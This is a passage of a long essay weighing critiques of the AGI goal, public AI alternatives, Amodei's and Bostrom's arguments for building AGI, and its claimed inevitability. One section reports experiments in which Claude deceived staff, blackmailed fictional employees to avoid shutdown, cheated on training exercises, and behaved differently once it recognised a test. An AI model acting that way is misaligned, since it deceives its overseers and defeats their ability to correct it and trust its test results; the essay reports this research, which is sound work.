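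But "most effective" is a comparison. Andreessen has considered other ways of organising technology and thinks they are worse, as Thatcher did with economic policy. He may be wrong, but the quotation doesn't show that he lacks imagination, and it is even weaker evidence that the public does.

### A Manhattan Project for culture

Morozov's simplest alternative needs no new technology. He wanted the government to fund "a Manhattan Project for culture and education" and the institutions that nurture them, mentioning scholarships and public libraries. He had already praised libraries in his 2020 essay *Digital socialism*, where he pointed out that we pay for them as a public good and don't make fifty of them compete to find the best one.

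He put no figure on the project. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money, which a rich country could afford. It is less clear what the money would achieve. Altman's claim that there is no alternative was about solving problems that seem too big for us, and Morozov's summary of the ideology covers both "fixing humanity" and expanding its intelligence. More libraries could plausibly rival AGI as a way to make people cleverer, but they would be a much slower way to cure a disease, if AGI can do that at all.

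### The AI We Deserve

In *The AI We Deserve*, the lead essay of a December 2024 Boston Review forum, Morozov (2024) went beyond wanting well-funded libraries and asked what computer scientists might have built if they had been shielded from the Cold War. He thought most critics never reached this question. "Realists" accept today's AI and want better oversight of it, while "refuseniks" reject it as tainted by its military origins. Both groups assume that no other kind of AI is possible.

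In his account, early AI suited the offices that paid for it. The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program that the RAND Corporation supported, worked best with a precisely stated goal and fixed rules. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said that the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists to fund it. McCarthy was saying that these other scientists would have spent some of the money on something else, which is good evidence of displacement because he benefited from the funding.

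For an alternative, Morozov turned to Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist whose essay on craftsmanship appeared in 1953, after his death. Storm contrasted a designer, who starts with a goal and looks for materials, with a Stone Age wanderer, who thinks of making a spear only after noticing a stone that already looks like a spearhead. He called the wanderer's approach "eolithism", after such stones, which are known as eoliths. Morozov called the broader kind of intelligence behind it "ecological reason", in which people discover their aims as they deal with the world. He believes that machines cannot have it but could help people use it.

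He found historical examples in Latin America:

- In Chile in the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's government commissioned Project Cybersyn, which was meant to give workers who now managed their industries statistics and charts to decide with.
- In Argentina, scientists at the Bariloche Foundation used computers to contest *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, and in particular the idea that poor countries must make sacrifices to save rich ones.
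- Oscar Varsavsky, a scientist turned activist, simulated different "styles" of national development so that citizens could compare their costs and choose. He called the method "numerical experimentation".

A coup ended Allende's government, and Morozov himself writes of the "tragic failure" of these experiments. He later said that Venezuela, Argentina and Peru had partially implemented numerical experimentation. In the United States, admirers of Storm founded a privately funded Environmental Ecology Lab, which took no practical political steps. Nicholas Negroponte, an architecture professor who knew its founders, later started the MIT Media Lab with corporate and Pentagon money, and its playfulness became a selling point for gadgets. Morozov concluded that better technology needs a radical political project behind it.

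These cases show that people imagined other uses for computers and that some governments paid for them, but not that the projects would have worked if they had lasted. The projects were also alternatives to AI's purposes more than to its abilities. The one in Chile, for example, was not another way to translate a letter or find a bug in a program.

### Where the respondents disagreed

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made the most damaging historical objection, which is that some of the best examples of computers that help people think came out of the system Morozov wanted to remove. J. C. R. Licklider, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, called his aim "man-computer symbiosis". He funded Douglas Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center and the network that became the internet. During the Vietnam War, protest led Congress to stop the military from paying for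 basic research. Licklider thought this narrowed ARPA to weapons work and left computing to corporate monopolies. If he was right, there might have been less of the technology Morozov likes without military money. Morozov replied to other parts of Tang's response but not to this point.

Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist whose work Morozov had discussed, was unimpressed by the idle wanderer. He thought that Morozov had left out care, and that care is not a kind of intelligence. In his view, a playful machine that doesn't care about anyone is no better than an efficient one. He also doubted that government control would be an improvement, given the governments we have. Morozov answered that care was central to his idea, and that he wanted a "non-AI project" that would use some of the same technology to develop people's moral, political and artistic judgment.

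The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2024) saw less need to start again. In *Trust Issues*, they agreed with Morozov that AI's origins have not ruined it. They saw nothing wrong with using it to pursue goals, such as Morozov's language learning. They objected to a few companies deciding in secret what the models learn and which questions they may answer. The musician Brian Eno also blamed ownership and cited social media as a warning, though he had found that making art with AI was like "getting the postcard instead of the holiday".

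Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, thought the realists' remedies would fail. They argued that offering nurses or tenants "a seat at the table" means little when a few firms hold nearly all the power, and that many public AI programmes "tinker at the edges" of what industry is already doing. Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes on technology and finance, wanted to tax venture capitalists harder, cut off their access to pension money and set up a public investment authority. Wendy Liu, a former software engineer, wanted people to stop expecting AI to save them, and thought it might then become "moderately useful". The journalist Brian Merchant wanted workers to be able to refuse AI altogether.

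Most respondents shared Morozov's dislike of corporate control, but they did not agree on an alternative. A government that wanted to follow their advice would have to choose between building its own models and helping people reject such models.

### Who would choose?

Morozov became more specific a year later, in his December 2025 essay *Socialism After AI*. He imagined many municipal, cooperative and activist AI projects developing alongside the corporate ones. A city might train an open model on public documents and local knowledge and use it in schools, clinics and housing offices, under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. He criticised Benanav's investment boards because they are based on the assumption that people already know what they value. In Morozov's view, people find this out partly by using the technology.

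Benanav replied that Morozov had skipped the central problem of economics. City-wide systems need data, specialists, computing power and energy, and Morozov never said who would decide which projects got them. Benanav also thought that generative AI was competing with the shift to clean energy for investment and political attention. (He wrote that AI agents "remain undelivered", which is out of date, but working agents need electricity too.)

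Morozov replied in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that he had asked for experiments "at scale, with real resources" and had never set local projects against collective control. But he treated arguments about dividing up scarce resources as a relic of the 1930s. He suspected that most people would rather colonise Mars than deliberate over which light to turn off.

He may be right about what wins elections. But his charge against AGI-ism depends on scarcity, because a society with unlimited money, talent and attention could have both AGI and a Manhattan Project for culture without one displacing the other. An inspiring vision would not give Benanav's school district more than its 100 million points to share.

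### Public models

Governments and volunteers have already built some of what these critics want. In 2022 the research collaboration BigScience produced BLOOM, a language model made with freely licensed data and code on publicly funded computers. A sister project, BigCode, makes models for programming, and Singapore's government built SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Schneier and Sanders offered these as models the public could trust. They gave no figures on the models' use or performance, but reported that OpenAI's score on a test of scientific reasoning had risen from about 30% to 78% in two years.

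India has had a clearer success, though more with digital services than with AI. Tang credits the country's publicly funded Agri Stack with bringing public services and payments to more than 100 million farmers without bank accounts. But Morozov thinks the wider India Stack mainly serves Indian capitalists who would rather not pay Silicon Valley.

By August 2026, Schneier and Sanders had proposed a bigger plan in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). If the two companies failed financially, the government would split their work between national laboratories, which would develop the models, and utilities like those that supply water, which would run the data centres. The new agencies would try to make AI as useful as possible to society instead of pursuing AGI. Schneier and Sanders noted that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public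 AI labs, and that these countries, along with Germany and Australia, let the public run AI models on national supercomputers. Ongweso had warned against copying the utilities model, because he wanted room for real experiments.

Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues for open models as a third way for middle powers, but concedes that only the United States and China can hope to control every layer of the technology. A middle power that wants independence from OpenAI may therefore have to depend on someone else.

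### Tools for people at work

Augmentation, as Engelbart and Winograd used the term, means making people more capable without replacing them. In the 1980s Winograd and Fernando Flores, who had commissioned Cybersyn while a minister in Allende's government, built a program called the Coordinator. Office workers used it to label each message, for example as a request or a promise, so that everyone knew what they had agreed to do. Winograd says the aim was to get people to take their commitments to each other seriously. Critics said it tightened managers' control.

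Tang's example from manufacturing was *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement. It built on the American W. Edwards Deming's idea that workers who understand the whole production process can keep improving it. Morozov objected that the factories remained hierarchical and were run mainly for productivity. A tool can make workers more capable while someone else still decides how that capability is used.

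The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, addressed that problem in a three-year contract it won after a strike in 2023. By Merchant's account, the contract let writers use AI as they saw fit in their own work. The union didn't need a different kind of AI to get this. But Merchant pointed out that the union is unusually powerful, and that many illustrators and copywriters are freelancers.

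### Dropping AGI as the goal

Some researchers want their own field to stop aiming at AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for one of the main machine-learning conferences, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. People use the word as if they agreed on its meaning. They make claims too vague to test. They treat choices about values as technical ones. They put off deciding what a tool is for by calling it general. They leave out the communities and disciplines that the tools affect. Luck or money can also decide which goals a field adopts (a "goal lottery").

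The history of AI supports the last point, since one line of research has crowded out a better one before. For decades researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, while the industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Neural networks recovered, which suggests that displacement can be reversed, but it took a very long time.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many specific goals instead of one vague one, a wider range of people choosing those goals, and computing power spread more evenly among those people. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is hardly more specific than AGI. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The authors dislike this goal even though it is very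 specific, so they mainly object to who sets the goals and for whose benefit.

They considered the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They admitted they couldn't rule this out, but thought the term would keep attracting hype however it was defined. The companies have not taken their advice. Two of the sixteen authors worked at Google, which is still competing to build the most capable models.

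### Has anything actually shrunk?

The enormous growth of AGI work doesn't by itself show that anything else shrank because of it. Schneier and Sanders put the research budget that the US Congress controls at $200 billion. Four technology companies planned to spend nearly four times as much in 2026, mostly on AI. To show displacement, a critic would need to find public money that was moved to AI, or private money that would otherwise have gone to one of the alternatives. Most investors in data centres would not otherwise have funded alternatives such as libraries.

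Morozov's prediction about libraries and scholarships has the least evidence. In 2023 he named no institution that had lost money to AI, and he named none in *The AI We Deserve*. American public libraries get most of their money from local taxes, so a city that cuts its library budget may simply be short of money. Better evidence of displacement would be a council closing a library branch because residents could now ask a chatbot, or a ministry moving scholarship money into computing.

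The evidence that alternatives are pushed aside is stronger in research. Schneier and Sanders say that the leading labs have poached scores of prominent academics from universities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that even top universities have a fraction of the computing power that many companies use, and that the amount needed to train leading models doubles every few months. The US government supports a shared research resource, NAIRR, to narrow the gap, but they describe equality with industry as only an aspiration. Myers West and Kak add that critical research inside Google and Microsoft flourished briefly until the companies lost patience with it. The companies did shrink an alternative in that case, but possibly because it threatened their profits rather than because they believed in AGI.

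A public laboratory can also grow and still fall behind. If it doubles its computers while the companies multiply theirs by ten, it can do more than before, but its computing power relative to theirs falls to a fifth of what it was. Work that needs the largest models then moves further out of its reach. For research on small models, or on how people use AI, falling behind may not matter.

The race has created some demand for alternatives. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that US bans and threats against American AI companies will push other governments to develop their own tools, possibly with Chinese code. The public labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore also count against the idea that nobody can now imagine AI outside Silicon Valley.

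### Whether the two goals compete

Defenders of AGI can reply that the systems built on the way to it already augment people, and Morozov's own experience supports them. He can't write code, yet ChatGPT helped him build an app in less than an afternoon that produces short stories, with audio, around the words he keeps forgetting. He wrote that he had never used such a powerful tool in over two decades of studying languages. Like Storm's wanderer, who noticed the stone, he started without a problem to solve. He noticed a feature in one service and wondered whether he could connect it to two others.

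The technology also spreads beyond the companies that pay for most of it. Schneier and Sanders say that free models are only a few months behind the best commercial ones, and that people can run the smaller free models on a laptop. Morozov's city could adapt one of these for its housing office without training its own. The city would still have no say in how the developer builds the next version, a complaint Schneier and Sanders had made about Meta's free Llama models.

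Morozov answered that one of his three services cost $99 a month, and that OpenAI has no reason to help people share answers when it charges for each query. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), went further. He said that AI companies promise investors a system that can do your job, so that your boss can fire you, keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. For a worker on $80,000, the AI company's half would be $40,000 a year. A $200 monthly subscription that helps the same worker do the job better brings in $2,400 a year. A company that needs to repay very large investments has an obvious reason to prefer selling a replacement for the worker, whatever its models can do for people who keep their jobs.

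The two goals therefore rely on the same technology but can conflict over how companies should develop and sell it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at their work. A tool that lets a nurse look after twice as many patients could be very valuable, but by that definition it is no closer to AGI if it still needs the nurse.

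## The case that safe AGI would be worth its costs

The people building AGI acknowledge that it could do harm. Altman signed the statement about extinction, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs by about 2030. Both think AGI would still be worth building if developers could make it safe. They and other proponents make four arguments: the benefits would be enormous, delay would lead to preventable deaths, gradual release gives institutions time to adapt, and if AGI is coming anyway, careful developers should lead its development.

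### The size of the benefits

More intelligent people do better at almost everything, from earning money to staying healthy, and intelligence gave us science, medicine and art. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that AI would therefore improve nearly everything by giving us more intelligence to use. Every child would have a tutor, every scientist an assistant, and every general a better adviser. He called developing AI "a moral obligation".

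The research Andreessen relies on compares people with each other, and clever people gain partly by getting a bigger share than others. If every applicant for a job became cleverer by the same amount, the employer would still hire only one of them. A new drug is different, because curing one patient takes nothing from the next. Andreessen also wrote that intelligence had raised living standards by a factor of about 10,000 over 4,000 years. Americans now produce about $75,000 each a year, so his figure would mean that people 4,000 years ago lived on about $7.50 a year.

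The literary scholar Alan Jacobs posted an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, complaining that it lists the achievements of intelligence but leaves out the weapons. He also pointed out a contradiction. Andreessen promises tutors that are "infinitely compassionate", but when discussing the danger of AI killing people, he says that AI is only code and no more alive than a toaster. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, recalled that Andreessen's venture capital firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. That history is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute them.

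A much more careful case came a year later. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asked how much extra intelligence helps with a given problem and what else holds it up. He dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person could do through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. (AI has already met one part of this description, by proving theorems that had been open for decades.)

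Amodei doesn't think intelligence solves everything. Cells grow at their own speed, no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Physicists can't choose between their theories by thinking harder if they lack data from a bigger particle accelerator. Laws and habits also slow progress.

He expects the most from biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as fast. His evidence is that the same few people keep making them, and that many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. So he guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress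 in biology in 5 to 10 years.

The CRISPR story is good evidence that scientists overlook things, but noticing an idea is only the start of making a medicine. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Unless that process changed, a drug that AI invented three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients in about the tenth or eleventh year.

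Some of his forecasts also go beyond his own method. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, though either would still be wonderful. He calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, that gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Countries that have already prevented most of those deaths can't repeat the gain, so the next doubling would depend on slowing ageing, and the past trend is weak evidence about whether that can be done.

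Amodei is less confident that everyone would benefit. He thinks about half of AI's health benefits might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries would grow by 20% a year, raising output per head in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400 after a decade. He says this will not happen by default, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. He therefore argues that the benefits could be very large but that people would have to work to share them, which is a weaker claim than the promise of universal benefit that Morozov accuses the industry of making.

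### The cost of delay

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent many of those deaths, people would die because of a delay, and anyone who wants one needs to show that it would save more lives than it would lose.

Suppose AGI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. Delaying it by a year would then result in 60 million deaths that it would have prevented. Cutting the risk that AGI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, since that is 1% of 8 billion. A year's delay would therefore save lives on average only if it cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 percentage points.

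This sum leaves out a good deal, and the omissions don't all favour the same side:

- Extinction would also prevent future lives. If 800 billion people would otherwise live from now on, the break-even figure falls from 0.75 points to 0.0075.
- It treats every death alike, although a catastrophe would kill children as well as the old.
- AGI might relieve pain and poverty, or take away people's work and freedom, without changing the number of deaths.
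- Ordinary medicine, or AI designed for one task, might prevent some of the same deaths.
- A war or a pandemic might strike during the delay, and AGI might have helped to stop it.
- A delay may not lower the risk at all if careful developers stop and reckless ones carry on.
- Most of the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, gives a fuller analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

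His simplest model assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone's death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

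The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be 33%. Many people would also refuse a 97% chance of dying, whatever they stood to gain. Bostrom allows for some of this reluctance in later versions, where each extra year is worth a little less than the one before.

The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching, which few people propose. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, he usually finds that the best delay is at most a few years. But his timing model gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That rate matches an average of 40 years left to live, but it implies 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that because most people die old.

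This makes a big difference to short delays. Suppose that the risk starts at 20%, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that all years of life count equally. With 200 million deaths a year, the best delay is about eight months. With 60 million, it is about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population would age in the meantime. Bostrom is still right that people die during a delay, but his arithmetic makes the best delay look shorter than it is.

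He also has a more realistic version in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study an actual AGI. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. On those assumptions, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. That would require a company to hold back the most valuable product in the world just after building it.

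The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds. Bostrom therefore thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would justify moving faster. But someone who is old and thinks catastrophe is likely could still want to wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and found it in both Bostrom's paper and a recent essay by Amodei.

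Counting future generations could reverse the conclusion. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be best when they lower the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he stressed that it left out factors needed for a decision "all things considered". His narrower question is reasonable, since governments do not usually give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but answering it doesn't settle whether humanity should hurry.

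### Gradual release

In its 2023 plan for AGI, OpenAI said it would release a series of increasingly powerful systems to avoid a situation with only "one shot to get it right". It argued that people could try each system and find its faults while the stakes were low, governments would have time to write rules, and the company could learn from its mistakes. OpenAI said it would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and risks of release shifted, for example if its releases began to speed up an unsafe race.

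This is a good reason to release an existing system rather than hide it until a much stronger one is ready, but it is not in itself a reason to build the stronger one. Releases can also follow each other quickly even when each step is small.

Amodei points out that AI is advancing faster than legislators can respond. In four years it went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies, and Congress can take that long to pass one law. He compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By the time legislators have adapted to one model, several newer ones may have been released.

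There is some evidence that releasing AI helps institutions learn how to respond to it. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst ones. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. Then Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten the computer systems behind banks and infrastructure. In Amodei's account, many policymakers became more open to action, and the Trump administration issued an executive order moving towards a larger role for government. But he thought the early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

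### Careful developers at the front

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained why someone who fears AI might still build it. If one company didn't, he argued, others would do so "nearly as fast", and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". But he wanted democracies to keep advanced chips from China and use the lead to proceed a little more carefully, and later in 2026 he called for developers to slow down.

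The argument depends on how likely AGI would be without the careful developer. Suppose that an AGI built by a careful company has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and one built by a careless company has a 20% chance. Suppose also that if the careful company joins the race, someone is certain to build AGI and each company is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is then 15%. If the careful company stays out, the careless one might never build AGI. The risk is 19% if the careless company has a 95% chance of succeeding, but only 12% if it has a 60% chance. Joining the race therefore makes everyone safer only if the careless company would have more than a 75% chance of building AGI on its own.

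A careful developer's case for building AGI depends on AGI being very likely, even if not inevitable, whatever the developer decides. It also depends on the developer not speeding up AGI development much by joining, which is hard to guarantee for a company that sells some of the best models in the world.

Amodei himself identifies another weakness, which is that the worst companies could endanger everybody, however well the best ones behave. Building AGI first doesn't stop a careless rival from building it later. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and on some models they add almost 5% to the cost of serving users. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out. Amodei concludes that only legislation can solve the problem, so much of the value of leading must come from influence over laws and other companies. He says that rivals have adopted parts of Constitutional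 AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of values, and that Anthropic helped to pass the California and New York laws.

The other arguments depend less on inevitability. A person who thinks that AGI would cure cancer can want it whether or not it is coming. Gradual release is useful if AGI is likely, or if society has decided that it wants AGI. The argument that delay would cause deaths assumes that delay is possible, because people can't be responsible for the effects of a delay they have no power to bring about. A proponent who says both that a pause would kill millions and that a pause can't happen may be right about one of these claims, but if a pause can't happen, the deaths it would cause are no reason to oppose it.

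### Who would own a safe AGI

Even if an AGI never harmed anyone on its own initiative, its owner could use it to replace a large part of the workforce and keep the profits, so promises of safety do not satisfy critics such as Morozov.

Altman and Amodei concede much of this. In February 2025 Altman wrote that technology tends to improve health and prosperity, but that increasing equality "does not seem technologically determined". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported his suggestion of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. That would widen access to AI without necessarily spreading income. A former translator could use a large compute budget to produce many translations, but the translator's former customers could do the same with theirs and might no longer need to pay for the work.

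Amodei is blunter about the danger. He can imagine AI producing personal fortunes well into the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 2% of US output, which today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion in January 2026. Amodei also worries that ordinary people have some influence over their rulers only as long as the economy needs their work, and that they may lose it along with their wages.

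In 2023 OpenAI pointed to protections in its structure. It had capped shareholders' returns, and its non-profit parent could cancel obligations to them for the sake of safety. But a company's promise to share its profits lasts only while the company wants to keep it or someone can enforce it, and OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

The promised medical benefits may need political change too. Effective drugs for HIV reached rich countries in the 1990s, but most Africans who needed them got them only after governments and donors agreed to pay. Amodei credits programmes like PEPFAR, the American government's HIV scheme, with saving tens of millions of lives. The example supports both sides, because treating those patients required scientists to invent the drugs and governments and donors to pay for them.

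### Amodei's economic policies

Amodei has answered the critics with policy proposals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he suggested that AI companies encourage customers to do more with the same staff, that rich firms keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value, and that wealthy people give more away. (Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth.) He also supported progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warned other billionaires that if they opposed a good version of the tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

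By June 2026 Amodei had made more detailed proposals. He wanted governments to track job losses closely, because they have data that no AI company can see. To slow the losses, he proposed tax incentives for employers that keep their staff, training grants, and wage insurance. A worker who moved from a $70,000 job to a $45,000 one, for example, would receive the $25,000 difference. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support either a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, or capital accounts for everyone. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could fund the basic income.

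Wage insurance only helps people who can find another job. Amodei fears that AI will be good at the new jobs as well as the old ones, so by his own reasoning the long-term payments matter most.

A basic income of $12,000 a year for 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related firms taking in about $3 trillion of revenue a year, so even a tax that took all of it would not cover the cost. But he also thinks that growth of 10% a year or more is possible. At 10%, a $30 trillion economy would produce about $18 trillion more a year after five years, and the basic income would take less than a quarter of that increase.

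If the growth arrives, a country could afford the payments. The difficulty is political, and it gets worse with time if Amodei is right that people lose influence when the economy no longer needs them. Voters would do better to secure the payments while they still have jobs. But Amodei reports that policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures that Anthropic favours, because AI makes so much money.

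A basic income for Americans would also do nothing for a call-centre worker in Manila. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share AI's benefits and coordinate their economic policies, but he writes mainly about the United States and does not say how much Americans should pay to people elsewhere. Without such payments, the profits from AGI could support everyone in the country that owns it and leave out most of humanity.

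Two of his other proposals relate to the promised benefits. He would require independent tests of the most powerful models and let the government block those that pose unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes the other three worse. He would also have drug regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, such as toxicity tests in several animal species. That would shorten the wait for new medicines, provided the simulations are as good as the experiments they replace.

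### Benefits and harms so far

The clearest gains up to 2026 are in software and mathematics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. This work is highly valuable, though much of the value so far has gone to the companies that make AI and to their customers.

One success in medicine is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. It shows that AI can speed up biology, but because it does only one thing, it also shows that scientists can get some of the benefit without AGI. Amodei reports that Claude gave his sister a better diagnosis than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. This is encouraging, but it is one case, told by the head of the company that sells Claude. In his June 2026 essay, he still described the acceleration of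 medicine, the largest promised benefit, as something that was likely to happen. The largest harm to workers was also still a forecast.

In January 2026 Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. His 2025 prediction about entry-level office work covered the next one to five years, so it could still come true. He expects AI to be worse for workers than earlier waves of automation because it is improving faster than they can retrain. It can also do similar work in finance, consulting and law at once, so people who lose one kind of job can't easily move to another. He adds that developers find each model's weak points and train the next model on them, which closes the gaps where people would otherwise still have work.

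Some economists reply that even if AI is better at everything, people will keep the work they do relatively well. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. The principle implies that people will have some work, but not that it will pay well. If an AI can do a day of accounting for $2 of computing, employers have little reason to pay an accountant more than that. Wages could stay higher if computing power were scarce and companies needed it for more valuable tasks, because AI accounting would then cost more.

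Amodei dismisses worries about data centres' water use as insignificant, and sees hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for economic fears. He accepts that they can push up electricity prices, and says AI companies should cover the increase, as Anthropic has pledged to do. That protects neighbours from higher bills but doesn't reduce the carbon dioxide from the power stations. He hopes AI will make clean energy cheaper in the future, but data centres are already using electricity.

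State-backed spies have already used AI to carry out large-scale cyberattacks, according to Amodei. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might double or triple a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. DNA suppliers are another weak point. An MIT study found that 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order would supply the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Amodei supports having governments require these companies to screen their orders.

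### How well developers can control their models

Every version of the benefit claim assumes that the AGI is safe, so the claim depends heavily on whether developers can make it safe. The evidence from Anthropic's own research is mixed. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, the model deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions. When they told it in a made-up scenario that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge. Models from other major developers often did the same.

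In another experiment, which ended better, researchers told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but left cheating possible in some of them. The model cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had taken on the role of a bad character. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them find flaws in the exercises. This strange remedy would have been hard to predict from theory.

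Critics call such experiments artificial because the researchers design situations that lead the model to misbehave, then act surprised when it does. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar situations that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training exercises.

He also has reasons for optimism. Researchers can now identify tens of millions of patterns of activity inside Claude, called features, that correspond to ideas people understand, and can change the model's behaviour by switching some of them on. His goal for 2026 was a Claude that "almost never" goes against the spirit of its written values. Even rare failures could be numerous if the model handled enough tasks. With 100 million tasks a day and one failure in a million, it would go wrong 100 times a day, and a capable model can do more harm each time.

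Testing might catch a dangerous model before its release, but models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of the tests that Anthropic gave it. In separate work, researchers altered a model's internals so that it would treat a test as a real situation, and it behaved worse.

In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test an AGI repeatedly before they launch it. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so about half of such systems would pass three in a row, even if they behaved no better during the tests than after launch.

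## Whether AGI is inevitable: arguments and historical cases

Amodei is building a technology he fears mainly because he thinks others would build it nearly as fast without him. If he is wrong, a careful company that joins the race may only add to the danger. Much of the case for building AGI therefore depends on a forecast of what everyone else will do, and people have made such forecasts for more than a century. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a law by which technology in general accelerates. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

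### Certain or only likely

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the claim from Adams to today's AI companies. Its modern form comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who announced in 1983 that a "singularity" was coming, a point at which technology would change human life beyond recognition. He was more certain that it would happen than how. In a paper for NASA ten years later, he gave three mechanisms. First, technological progress would keep accelerating. Second, machines would learn to improve themselves, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which each improved machine built a better one. Third, people would do anything to reach the singularity first because the winner stood to gain so much.

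Only the competition mechanism concerns what people decide to do, and it is the one behind Amodei's argument.

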